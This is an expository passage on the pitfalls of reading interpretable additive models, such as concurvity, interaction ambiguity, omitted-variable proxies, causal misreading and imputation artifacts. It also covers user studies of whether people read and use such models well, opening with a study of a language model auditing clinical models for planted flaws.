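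In the most demanding test so far, the language model had to find flaws without seeing any curves. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained EBMs, logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks on data from a stroke trial. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of these models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and see the predictions, but it found the flaw in 23 of the 24 copies, including every neural network.

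This weakens the argument that kept the neural networks out of the pneumonia trial, because a team can now search an opaque model for unsuspected faults. However, the planted flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. Also, when a team finds a flaw in a neural network, there is no term it can delete to fix it.

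False alarms were common, especially for EBMs. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 22.5 problems per audit of an EBM, against 1.5 for a logistic regression. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in the model, with a median size of 0.15 in log-odds. However, 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The planted flaw was nearly always first on the list, so a reader with little time could start there.

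GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Surprises in a fitted model are therefore often noise, and checking them on new data removes many. But the asthma pattern would have passed that check, since asthmatics in the next year's data would also have survived more often. Recognising it as dangerous required doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics and what the model would be used to decide.

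## Finding where a readable model misleads

An additive model's curves show exactly how it calculates a prediction. Readers usually want to use them to answer other questions too, such as whether race matters in a county's re-arrest records, or how much energy a factory would use if it made larger batches. A curve can show exactly what the model does and still lead readers to the wrong answer.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

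One way to check how far to trust a curve is to fit another kind of additive model to the same data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared nine fitting methods on ten data sets, ranging from 457 heart patients to 284,807 credit transactions. The methods included the EBM, splines, XGBoost with one split per tree, and a fused lasso, which penalises differences between neighbouring points on a curve and so leaves long flat stretches. They also built a greedy EBM, which always adds its next tree to the feature that reduces the error most and therefore relies on fewer features.

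The six best methods had average test AUCs between 0.862 and 0.866. On the Broward County data, however, the greedy EBM showed almost no effect of race on re-offending, while the splines and the fused lasso showed a clear one. The length of a person's stay had no effect in the fused lasso, but risk rose steeply with it in the spline model. The AUCs of these three models differed by only 0.003.

Such disagreements arise where the data hardly constrain a curve. If few people stayed longer than a year, the curve beyond that point barely changes the total error, so its shape depends on the fitting method. Chang and colleagues showed this by replacing the real outcomes with the predictions of a known additive model and refitting every method. Each method recovered the curves best when a model of its own kind had produced the outcomes. The tree-based methods put a jump at a systolic blood pressure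 of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. The same paper claims that dips near 175, 200 and 225 in the real data reflect the thresholds at which doctors start treatment. The dips may be real, but the false jump weakens this claim because it shows that a tree-based curve alone can't establish that they are.

No method was reliable in every case. Chang and colleagues scored how closely each method recovered the known curves, from 0 for the worst method on a data set to 100 for the best, and kept each method's lowest score across five kinds of true model. These lowest scores averaged 54 for the fused lasso, 52 for XGBoost, 38 for the EBM, 35 for splines and 23 for the greedy EBM. A good test AUC was an especially poor sign that the curves were right when the method was splines.

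They also measured how evenly each model relies on its features. They removed all the features from the model, put them back one at a time with the most useful first, and recorded how quickly the test error fell. A score near 0 means that one or two features account for almost all of the drop in error, and a score near 50 means that all features contribute equally. The EBM averaged 20.4 and the greedy EBM 16.2.

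Relying on few features can harm small groups. This table shows how much higher the greedy EBM's loss was than the ordinary EBM's:

| Data | Group | People | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Everyone | 32,561 | 5.3% |
| Income | White | 27,816 | 5.2% |
| Income | "Other" race | 271 | 19.1% |
| Re-offending | Everyone | 6,172 | 0.5% |
| Re-offending | White | 2,103 | 0.0% |
| Re-offending | Asian | 31 | 6.5% |
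| Re-offending | Native American | 11 | −2.3% |

A greedy method selects for the largest reduction in total loss, and a feature that matters to only 31 of 6,172 people can hardly reduce it. The re-offending figures are weak evidence, because groups of 31 and 11 people are too small to show a reliable difference. The income figures are stronger evidence, although the greedy model was also worse for everyone there. A builder can check for the problem by calculating each group's loss and reporting it with the group's size.

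In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) later fitted additive models by several methods, including backfitting, neural networks and boosted trees, and found that the curves agreed across the methods that converged. Some disagreements between curves may therefore come from incomplete fitting or heavy penalties rather than from the data. But the main experiments used Californian house prices, with about 20,000 cases and only eight features, so most of the curves were fitted to plenty of data.

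An analyst can draw the curves from a tree-based method and a spline on the same graph. The shape probably comes from the data wherever the two curves agree. If they differ over some range, the analyst should check how many cases are in that range before choosing the curve that looks more sensible.

### When two features share one effect

Plenty of data won't settle the curves of two features that nearly always move together. Suppose that a hospital measures the same quantity with two instruments, and that the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of it. Three linear models with different weights on the two readings give these predictions:

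| Patient | First reading | Second reading | Weights +1 and 0 | Weights 0 and +1 | Weights +5 and −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| C (second instrument fails) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

The three models make almost the same predictions for patients A and B. But people inspecting them would draw opposite conclusions about the second reading, which has no effect in one model, raises the prediction in another and strongly lowers it in the third. The data fix the sum of the two weights at about 1 but barely constrain how it is divided between them. That division affects the predictions when the two readings differ, as they do for patient C.

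The general name for this problem in additive models is *concurvity*. It occurs when a set of curves, one per feature and not all flat, adds up to the same constant for every case in the data. Adding any multiple of those curves to the model then leaves every prediction unchanged. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that a table of correlations would miss. If x₁ follows a bell curve centred on zero and x₂ is its absolute value, their correlation is zero. But the curve |x₁| exactly reproduces x₂, so a model can move the effect freely from one feature to the other.

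Even near-concurvity can leave a model that predicts very well with badly wrong curves. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that in a model with two additive parts, the mean squared error of each part can be up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of the whole prediction, excluding noise. Here ρ is the highest correlation that any curves of the two parts can reach. The factor is about 5 at ρ = 0.9 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99.

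Refitting the model usually exposes the problem. Siems and colleagues trained the same neural additive model on Californian house prices from 60 random starting points. The importance of income stayed stable across runs, but the importance of correlated features, such as the number of bedrooms and the number of households in a district, varied widely. The curves for households and population were large but mostly cancelled each other out. Large opposite curves for two related features are a warning sign. Wide error bars are another, though a reader may wrongly conclude from them that neither feature matters, when the uncertainty is only about how the effect is divided between the two.

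Siems and colleagues reduce concurvity with a penalty. During training they minimise

loss + λ · (average of |correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ)| over all pairs of features)

In the hospital example, the contributions 5x₁ and −4x₂ have a correlation close to −1, so the penalty on them is nearly as large as it can be. With weights of +1 and 0, the second contribution is always zero and there is no penalty. Training therefore pushes the model towards using one reading and ignoring the other. On the house prices, the penalty made the curves and importances much more consistent between runs, and showed that households and population both had small effects. It also raised the test error by about 10%, from about 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues still regard the accuracy as high, but that is a substantial increase to accept for more consistent curves.

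The penalty has other limits. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) points out that when two features are identical, the one that survives is arbitrary, and shows that curves with a low correlation can still depend on each other nonlinearly. Sometimes the contributions should be correlated. If blood pressure rises with age and both raise the risk of a stroke, a correct model has two correlated contributions, and removing the correlation makes it wrong. Pfeuffer and colleagues show formally that doing so changes the quantity the model estimates.

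A reader who doesn't need separate effects can avoid the problem by judging correlated features together. With weights of +5 and −4, the two readings look very important separately, but together they contribute only about 1 per unit. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) reports a similar case in artificial data, where two correlated features had nearly opposite curves and equal individual importance. It proposes measuring importance for groups of features.

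### One function written in several ways

Interactions add another ambiguity, which exists even when the features are unrelated. In the earlier example, patients stayed in hospital for 1 day with neither condition, 3 days with only diabetes, 2 days with only an infection and 8 days with both. Let a be 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and let b do the same for infection. The formula 1 + 2a + b + 4ab gives all four stays exactly. So does the centred model from before, with ±2 for diabetes, ±1.5 for infection and ±1 for the interaction. But the effect of an infection on its own now appears to be 1 day, where the centred model shows a difference of 3:

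| Form of the model | Printed effect of an infection | Patients it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2a + b + 4ab | 1 day | Those without diabetes |
| Centred curves | 3 days | The average over four equal groups |
| 8 − 6(1 − a) − 5(1 − b) + 4(1 − a)(1 − b) | 5 days | Those with diabetes |

Each of these figures is a correct answer to a different question. It is a mistake to read a term as "the effect of an infection" without checking how much of that effect is in the interaction.

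*Purification* removes the ambiguity by moving as much as possible out of the interactions and into the single-feature curves. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give a procedure for any model whose terms are tables of values, which includes the EBM. In the first form above, the interaction table contains 4 for patients with both conditions and 0 for everyone else. Purification proceeds as follows:

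1. The average of the diabetes row is 2. Subtract 2 from that row, which leaves −2 and +2, and add 2 to the effect of diabetes, which becomes 4.
2. The column averages are now −1 without an infection and +1 with one. Subtract them from the columns and add them to the infection curve, so that the effect of an infection grows from 1 to 3.
3. Centre both curves and move their averages into the baseline, which becomes 3.5.

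The interaction table now contains +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the model is now the centred one. Its predictions have not changed. One pass is enough here because the four groups are equally large. With unequal groups, the procedure repeats the first two steps, and Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly.

Purifying real models led to large changes. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the heat map for latitude and longitude had put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. After purification, the map showed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco instead. An EBM needs less correction because it fits its single-feature curves first. In an EBM of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve but noticeably altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appeared in many interactions.

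The purified form still depends on the mix of patients. If only one patient in ten has diabetes, and infections are equally common with and without it, the average effect of an infection is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 days instead of 3. Two hospitals could therefore publish different infection curves for the same model. Lengerich and colleagues weighted the COMPAS cases in three ways and found that the strength of the effects varied considerably. Anyone who publishes a purified model should state which population the averages are based on.

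Purification also doesn't gather a feature's whole effect in one place. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* describes a bicycle rental model in which the hour of the day has one curve and seven heat maps. Changing the hour from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowers the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals in the middle 90% of cases, depending on the other features. A reader who wants the effect for one day has to look it up in all eight plots, or have a computer change the hour and compare the predictions.

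### What a missing feature does not show

A reader may conclude that a model ignores race because race isn't among its features. But the remaining features can carry the effect of an absent one, as wheezing did for asthma in the earlier example. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove how much they carry. If the outcome depends on the sum of f(x) and h(z), and the analyst leaves z out, the best-fitting model learns

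f(x) + (average of h(z) among cases with the same x)

Suppose that belonging to some group adds 10 to a predicted cost, and that 80% of people in one postcode belong to it and 20% in another. A model without the group feature adds 8 for the first postcode and 2 for the second. Its reader sees a difference of 6 between the postcodes, even though the postcode itself has no effect on the cost.

The same can happen when the feature is available but the fitting method barely uses it. Chang and colleagues found that the greedy EBM gave race and sex little or no effect on re-offending and income, while the ordinary EBM gave them larger effects. They suspect that the greedy model captures the same patterns through correlated features, and they recommend the ordinary EBM for finding bias. They acknowledge there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the true causes.

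Removing a sensitive feature can make a model less accurate for the people the removal is supposed to protect. When Chang and colleagues removed sex from the EBM for income, the loss rose by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

A feature's presence in a model is equally poor evidence that it matters. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which one feature affected the outcome directly and another did so only by influencing other features. A neural additive model had a test error of 0.528 with the direct feature and 0.539 with the indirect one in its place, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs.

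An auditor can look for a hidden substitute by trying to predict the missing feature from those in the model. If this succeeds, the model's features contain enough information for it to treat the groups differently. The auditor can then compare the model's predictions and error rates between the groups. Both checks require a record of the missing feature, which organisations sometimes avoid collecting for legal reasons.

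If the feature was recorded, the builder can follow Caruana's advice to keep it during fitting and edit its term afterwards. Leaving the feature out and correcting the predictions later is less reliable. In simulations by Pfeuffer and colleagues, a common correction removed all correlation between the predictions and the omitted feature, but the estimated effects were still wrong, and the error grew with the strength of that feature.

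### Reading associations as causes

An additive model's curve for a feature such as age compares people who differ in that feature but are alike in the other recorded features. Even with a complete set of features, changing one would not necessarily change the outcome by the amount on the curve.

Suppose a factory uses 10 units of energy for every item in a batch and always assigns one worker per 10 items. The formula 5 × items + 50 × workers predicts its energy use perfectly. For a batch of 200 items with 20 workers, it gives 2,000, which is correct. If a manager changes the number of items to 300 but leaves the number of workers at 20, the formula gives 2,500, when the true figure is 3,000. The error arises because half of the items' effect is included in the coefficient for workers, who use no energy in this example.

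Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, tested a more complicated version with 8,000 simulated batches. Batch size and productivity determined energy use, while the number of workers was only related to batch size. Besides GAMs, the study used symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas. The ordinary models used every feature. The causal models were based on a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each variable that has causes had its own GAM or formula, with only its direct causes as inputs. To predict energy use if every batch had 300 items, the analyst sets the size to 300, predicts the variables that depend on it, and uses those predictions to calculate the energy.

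| Model | Error on ordinary test batches | Error when every batch has 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| GAM with all features | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| GAMs that follow the graph | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Short formula with all features | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| Short formulas that follow the graph | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The errors are percentages of total energy use. The ordinary test results show no sign of the failure in the last column. The worst of these models was also perhaps the easiest to read, since its formula used only productivity and the number of workers and left out batch size.

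The advantage was much smaller on four benchmark data sets. The median error in predicting the effect of an intervention was 105% for the causal GAMs and 112% for the ordinary ones, too high for either to be much use. Zapata Gonzalez gave the causal models the correct graph in all of these tests. In a real factory, someone would have to draw the graph from expert knowledge or infer it from data, and the study didn't test the effect of a wrong arrow. A readable causal model does at least show its assumptions, so an engineer who knows that workers don't consume energy can object to an arrow that implies they do.

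Pfeuffer and colleagues use a more modest approach for neural networks that analyze images. A network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans may predict a higher risk for any brain that looks male, because misuse is more common among men. They refit the network's last layer with sex as a separate additive term, so the image term no longer has to act as a proxy for sex. They stress that the resulting effects are statistical, and that interpreting them as causal would require further assumptions, such as that there are no unmeasured common causes.

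Where it is possible and ethical, an experiment gives a better answer than any of these models. The factory could run a few batches of 300 items and measure the energy used.

### Features that don't mean what their names suggest

Readers also have to know what each recorded value stands for. In intensive care data, the PF ratio measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Chang and colleagues found that the EBM's predicted risk drops sharply at exactly 332. Staff seldom measured the ratio in healthier patients, and somebody later filled the gaps with the average, 332. The drop therefore describes untested patients rather than those whose ratio was measured at 332. The spline spread the drop over values from 300 to 600, so it underestimated the risk of patients who really had such readings.

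A sharp jump or dip at a single value, especially at the average or at zero, is a good reason to check how the data were prepared. If missing values were filled in with that number, recording "not measured" as a separate category lets the model give it its own effect. Named concepts inside a neural network can also mislead, because a concept's score may carry information that its name doesn't suggest.

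Features that a computer constructs are even harder to interpret. *SeqMaestro* describes an additive model with ten features that programs calculate from biological sequences. The model has no interactions, so ten curves show all of it, but readers can interpret the curves only if they understand what each program measures. The paper recommends finding where each curve changes and counting the sequences that support each change.

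Log-odds weights are also easy to misread, because the same weight changes different people's probabilities by different amounts. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) replace the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1. A weight of 1.61 then adds 31 percentage points to everyone's probability, up to the limit of 1. On public credit data, the change barely affected the ranking of applicants but made the probabilities somewhat less well calibrated.

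### Searching the set of near-equal models

Many of these doubts depend on whether a pattern appears in one good model or in all of them. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, by Zhong, Chen and colleagues, offers a way to check this by approximating the Rashomon set of additive models for a data set. This set typically contains the models whose penalised loss is within 1% of the lowest.

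Once the bins of every curve are fixed, a model is a list of weights, one per bin, and so a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The near-equal models form a single rounded region around the best one. The method fits the largest ellipsoid that lies almost entirely inside this region. It starts from the curvature of the loss at the best model, then enlarges the ellipsoid, with a penalty whenever a randomly drawn model inside it has too high a loss. In the example of the two instruments, the ellipse would be long and thin, stretching along the line where the two weights add up to 1, which contains all three models in the table.

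A computer can search the ellipsoid for the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any near-equal model, much faster than it could refit thousands of models. In data on 768 women tested for diabetes, blood glucose was more important than any other feature even at its minimum importance, so no accurate model of this kind can do without it. A low minimum is harder to interpret. Each of the two hospital readings can have an importance of zero because the other can replace it, but a model with neither would be useless. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) shows this kind of substitution in a pool of 1,000 near-equal sparse linear models of artificial data, where two correlated features were almost interchangeable.

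The search can also test a particular shape. In the diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure fell overall but jumped near 60. Zhong and colleagues looked for a model that fit about as well but whose curve never rose, and found one in 0.04 seconds, so the data don't require the rise. They also tried to remove the jump by raising the part of the curve to its left. No model that fit about as well had exactly that shape, and the closest one kept a small jump. An expert who edits a curve can use this check to see whether the edit contradicts the data or only chooses among models that fit about equally well.

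Zhong and colleagues also examined the dip in the PF ratio. They drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid, and 7,012 of them had a dip near 330. In some of the others, the curve jumped upwards there. They attributed this to the small number of patients in that bin, about three out of 24,508. This fits poorly with Chang and colleagues' explanation, since a bin full of filled-in values should contain many patients. The two papers may be describing neighbouring bins. Counting models can show that a dip is uncertain, but the analyst still has to look at the records to find the cause.

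The method samples and approximates the set rather than listing every model, and its results depend on the chosen margin and bins. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that the computation takes minutes for most problems of reasonable size. Zhang and colleagues also favour giving experts several models to choose from, because the data alone often aren't enough to identify the right features. But all the models in the set are trained on the same records, so nearly every accurate model of the pneumonia data would presumably contain the asthma effect.

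## Testing whether people can use the model

People can misread any curve or points table, and even when a model is simulatable in Lipton's sense, only an experiment can show how many nurses or judges manage to work through it. In experiments, readers can often work out what a small model will predict. It is much less clear that seeing the model helps them make better decisions, and in some experiments it made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

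### Setting up the test

Suppose a hospital has a points score for readmission and wants to know whether nurses benefit from seeing the points. It recruits nurses who would use the score and randomly assigns them to three groups, which all judge the same patients. The first group sees each patient's record, the predicted risk and the points table. The second sees the records and predicted risks but not the table. The third sees only the records. If the hospital compared only the first and third groups, it couldn't tell whether the nurses had gained from the table or just from having a prediction.

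The hospital's test should include a few patients for whom the model is badly wrong. If the model is right about every patient, the test can't distinguish a nurse who copies its predictions without thinking from one who understands the model.

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Can the nurse predict the model's output? | Distance between the nurse's guess and the output, before the nurse sees it |
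| Can the nurse say what would change it? | Share of the nurse's suggested changes that do reverse the prediction |
| Does the nurse follow the model? | Weight of advice: how far the nurse's estimate moves after seeing the prediction, divided by the original gap between the two |
| Does the nurse correct its mistakes? | Distance between the nurse's final estimate and the prediction, for patients the model gets wrong |
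| Does the nurse decide better? | Error of the nurse's final estimate or decision |

For example, a nurse who first puts the risk at 10%, sees a prediction of 30% and settles on 25% has a weight of advice of 15/20 = 0.75. A high value is desirable only when the model is right, so the hospital should report it separately for right and wrong predictions. For yes-or-no decisions, experimenters measure how often people agree with the model (the agreement fraction), or how often they switch to its answer after first disagreeing (the switch fraction).

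The nurse has to give first estimates before learning anything about the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot in which people estimated an apartment's price and then saw a model's prediction, one apartment after another. People who could see a model with only two weights soon gave first estimates close to its predictions, probably because they had learned the weights. This is a benefit of a short model, but it makes the weight of advice hard to interpret. In the full experiment, participants therefore gave all their first estimates before the researchers mentioned a model.

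The test may need more nurses than the hospital expects. If 50% of nurses would catch a certain mistake without the table and 65% would catch it with the table, the hospital needs about 170 nurses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs fewer if each nurse judges several cases that include such a mistake.

Researchers skip recruiting a model's real readers more often than any other step. The tables in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI, list 16 studies of crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) and only one study of participants classed as users.

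### Reading weights and rules

How well people use weights and rules depends on the data and the question. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 online participants to predict a model's yes-or-no output for wines or mushrooms from six features. Each participant had the weights of a linear model, a small decision tree, or a mixture of the two. In some trials the explanation was on the screen, and in the rest participants had to remember it.

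With the tree on the screen, participants got 78.7% of the mushrooms and 74.8% of the wines right, where guessing would give 50%. From memory, they got 63.9% of each right. Weights were easier to remember, since taking them off the screen made no significant difference. Participants did better with weights than with the tree when judging wines from memory (72.3%), but worse when judging mushrooms with the model on the screen (65.6%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data are less linear and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. A builder therefore can't assume that one form is always easier to read than the other.

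Participants also had to change one feature to reverse the prediction, as a refused loan applicant would want to do. For wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. All these figures understate how well people could use a model they can read directly, because the weights and rules only approximated a neural network. The approximations matched the network in 90% of the trials, so even a participant who followed them perfectly would have predicted only 90% of its outputs correctly.

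One difficulty with rule lists is that each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) tested how well people who could program used a rule list for diabetes risk and a much larger decision tree. One question required them to notice that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. The larger model was easier to use here because a reader can follow one branch and ignore the others. The study was meant to promote the trees, so an independent replication would be useful.

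Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions. The table shows the average extra time for each correct answer:

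| Addition to the rules | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One newly defined concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One term in each rule's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more appearance of the same condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

The figures in the last row could be due to chance, and so could those for lines and output terms in one of the two versions. New concepts slowed these readers most, and the effect is clear in both versions. Most penalties on model size miss this kind of complexity because they count only rules or terms.

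Giving a concept a name also slowed people down. If several rules apply to patients who are "over 80 or living alone", a builder could define such patients as "frail" at the top and use that word in the rules, or write out the condition each time. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules included the full conditions, although Lage and colleagues had expected definitions to save time. Definitions may make a set of rules harder to scan. The delay is probably smaller for terms that readers already know, such as the names of brain-wave patterns in a seizure score for neurologists.

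None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people facing harder rules seem to have taken longer instead of making more mistakes. A nurse with 20 seconds for each patient might not be able to take longer. Participants were slower and less accurate when asked whether a changed input would change the answer than when asked for a plain prediction, which agrees with the results for wines.

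Both of these online studies dropped many people who failed the initial questions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues analysed 340 people and excluded another 300. Some of those excluded were no doubt rushing to get paid, but the published accuracy covers only readers who had already shown that they understood the task.

### Reading curves and log-odds

Doctors seem to read the curves of an additive model fairly well. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, asked doctors to judge statements about important properties of these curves. The doctors got 83% of 360 answers right, where guessing would give 50%, and typically felt "certain" that they had understood. They had more trouble as the curves became more complicated. One wrong answer in six is still a lot if doctors rely on the curves to decide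 whom to admit, especially when they feel certain.

Heat maps are harder to read than curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a test of CALMs, additive models that give a feature different curves under different conditions. The researchers asked 25 people how a model's prediction of bicycle rentals would change as the hour changed. Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly from the conditional curves and 34% from a single curve plus heat maps. Experience did not help with the heat maps, since the 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning got 65.4% right with the curves but only 30.8% with the heat maps. Everyone saw the two displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the gap. A builder who adds heat maps for a small gain in accuracy should probably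 assume that many readers will misread them.

Readers also have to convert curves and weights from the log-odds scale to find out how much a person's probability changes. Dervovic and colleagues tested whether 36 AI researchers and practitioners at their own company, JPMorgan Chase, could do this. Each participant saw the weights of small models with two features, the current output and a change to one feature, then chose the size of the resulting change from four options or answered "don't know". For logistic models, "don't know" was the most common response. With the researchers' piecewise linear version, which replaces the log-odds curve with a straight line, most answers were correct, and the success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95% interval) than with logistic models. For the direction of the change, the gain was only 3 to 16 points, because the sign of a weight gives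 the direction in both versions.

The logistic version was especially hard because participants did not know what type of model they were looking at and had to infer the log-odds curve from a few worked examples. The result doesn't show that people would struggle with a points score that comes with a printed table of risks, since the table converts points to risks for them. The linear version also has a drawback in medicine, because it turns any risk below about 7% into zero, and many patients whom a hospital wants to tell apart have risks in that range.

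### Whether people decide better with the model in view

Understanding a model is useful to a nurse or lender mainly if it improves their decisions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues tested this with an additive model of hourly bicycle rentals. Their 280 online participants each made 20 predictions from six features, such as temperature and time of day, and earned more for accurate ones. All were told that the model was off by about 80 bikes on average. Half also saw the model's six curves before they started.

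Some participants had to choose in advance whether to use the model. Of those who had seen the curves, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of the others. The average error was 108.8 bikes with the curves and 115.9 without. Both differences favour the curves, but either could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with the curves making people from about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the model to 18 points more likely. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect as small as the one on error.

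Letting people adjust the prediction had a clearer effect. Of the participants who could change it by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept it unchanged. The group that could adjust it also made smaller errors. If an organisation's staff ignore a good model, letting them adjust its predictions may therefore help more than showing them graphs.

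The most detailed evidence comes from the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first three used two linear models that made the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments. One model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features. Participants saw either the model's weights or just its prediction, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

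Showing people the two-feature model made it much easier for them to simulate. In the first two experiments, their average error in guessing its prediction was lower than in the other groups by roughly 0.9 and 1.0 standard deviations. But they did not follow it any more closely than people followed the hidden eight-feature model, whether the researchers measured distance from the model's predictions or weight of advice. This was true even in the first experiment, where they reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On ordinary apartments, participants with any model beat those without one, but they would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

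To test whether people caught mistakes, the researchers used apartments that both models greatly overpriced. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the prediction regardless of the number of bedrooms, so an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms got an absurdly high price. The table shows how much *less* people corrected the prediction when they could see the weights. It converts the published test statistics into standard deviations:

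| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Reduction in correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing any model | None (0.01) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-feature model only, no guessing of its output | 0.37 and 0.35 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message that the apartment was unusual | None (0.00) and 0.16 |

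Experiment 4 used two unusual apartments, so there are two figures. The 0.16 is small enough to be due to chance, but it is nearly half the corresponding effect without a warning, so the warning may not have completely removed the problem for the more unusual apartment.

These effects are modest and appeared in three of the four experiments. They still contradict Rudin's expectation about judges and COMPAS that people will notice what a visible model leaves out. The two-feature apartment model ignored the number of bedrooms, and people who could see this omission adjusted for it less than people who couldn't.

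*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a clinical study, did find a benefit from transparency. It compared transparent and opaque AI help for people marking arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep. Its measure, F1, combines the share of real arousals that people marked with the share of their marks that were real. Transparent help raised F1 by an average of 18% relative to opaque help, and by about 30% when people used the AI for quality control. Users also rated transparent help one or two points higher for usefulness and trust. However, counts of arousals per patient did not improve significantly. The study also compared two ways of presenting AI help, so it is weak evidence about whether a points score or an additive model would have the same effect.

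### Replies to the disappointing results

Most of these participants were lay people, and defenders of readable models can object that lay people are not asked to overrule bail scores. But people who know about machine learning seem to have trouble too. The practitioners at JPMorgan Chase struggled with logistic weights, and the experts in the bicycle study misread heat maps. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools, InterpretML's additive models and SHAP, which divides an opaque model's prediction among its features. They concluded that data scientists tended to trust both tools too much and misused them. One of the researchers was Caruana, a leading advocate of additive models, so this criticism did not come only from opponents.

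Knowledge of the subject is a more promising remedy, since it let physicians recognise the asthma effect as dangerous. Hegselmann's study shows that doctors can read most curves, but answering questions about a curve is easier than noticing, unprompted, that it is misleading for the patient they are treating. The sleep study is the best evidence that transparency helps people doing their own work.

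Another reply is that the tasks were artificial. This has some force for the alien rules, because a reader who knows nothing about aliens can't notice that a rule is absurd, and noticing absurd rules is the main thing a doctor could contribute. The reply is weaker for the apartments, since most adults know that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is odd, and participants without any model priced a similar apartment better than those who had one.

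Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment. The effect of the warning supports this, as does the fact that people who saw all eight weights did worst at simulating the model and at pricing ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. But people in the fourth experiment saw only two weights and a constant, which is not much to take in. Part of the effect may occur because a number looks more reasonable to people who can see where it came from, a possibility the researchers raised before the first experiment. If this is right, shortening a model will not solve the problem, because the shortest models are the easiest to follow even when their answers are wrong.

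The best reply is that people need to see a model's structure when they audit it, before anyone uses it, rather than during each decision. In the apartment study, for example, the researchers designed the misleading apartments by looking at the weights and noticing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Participants could see the same weights, but they had to price one apartment after another. An auditor has time to look for inputs that would produce a bad prediction, and can fix the model once for everyone.

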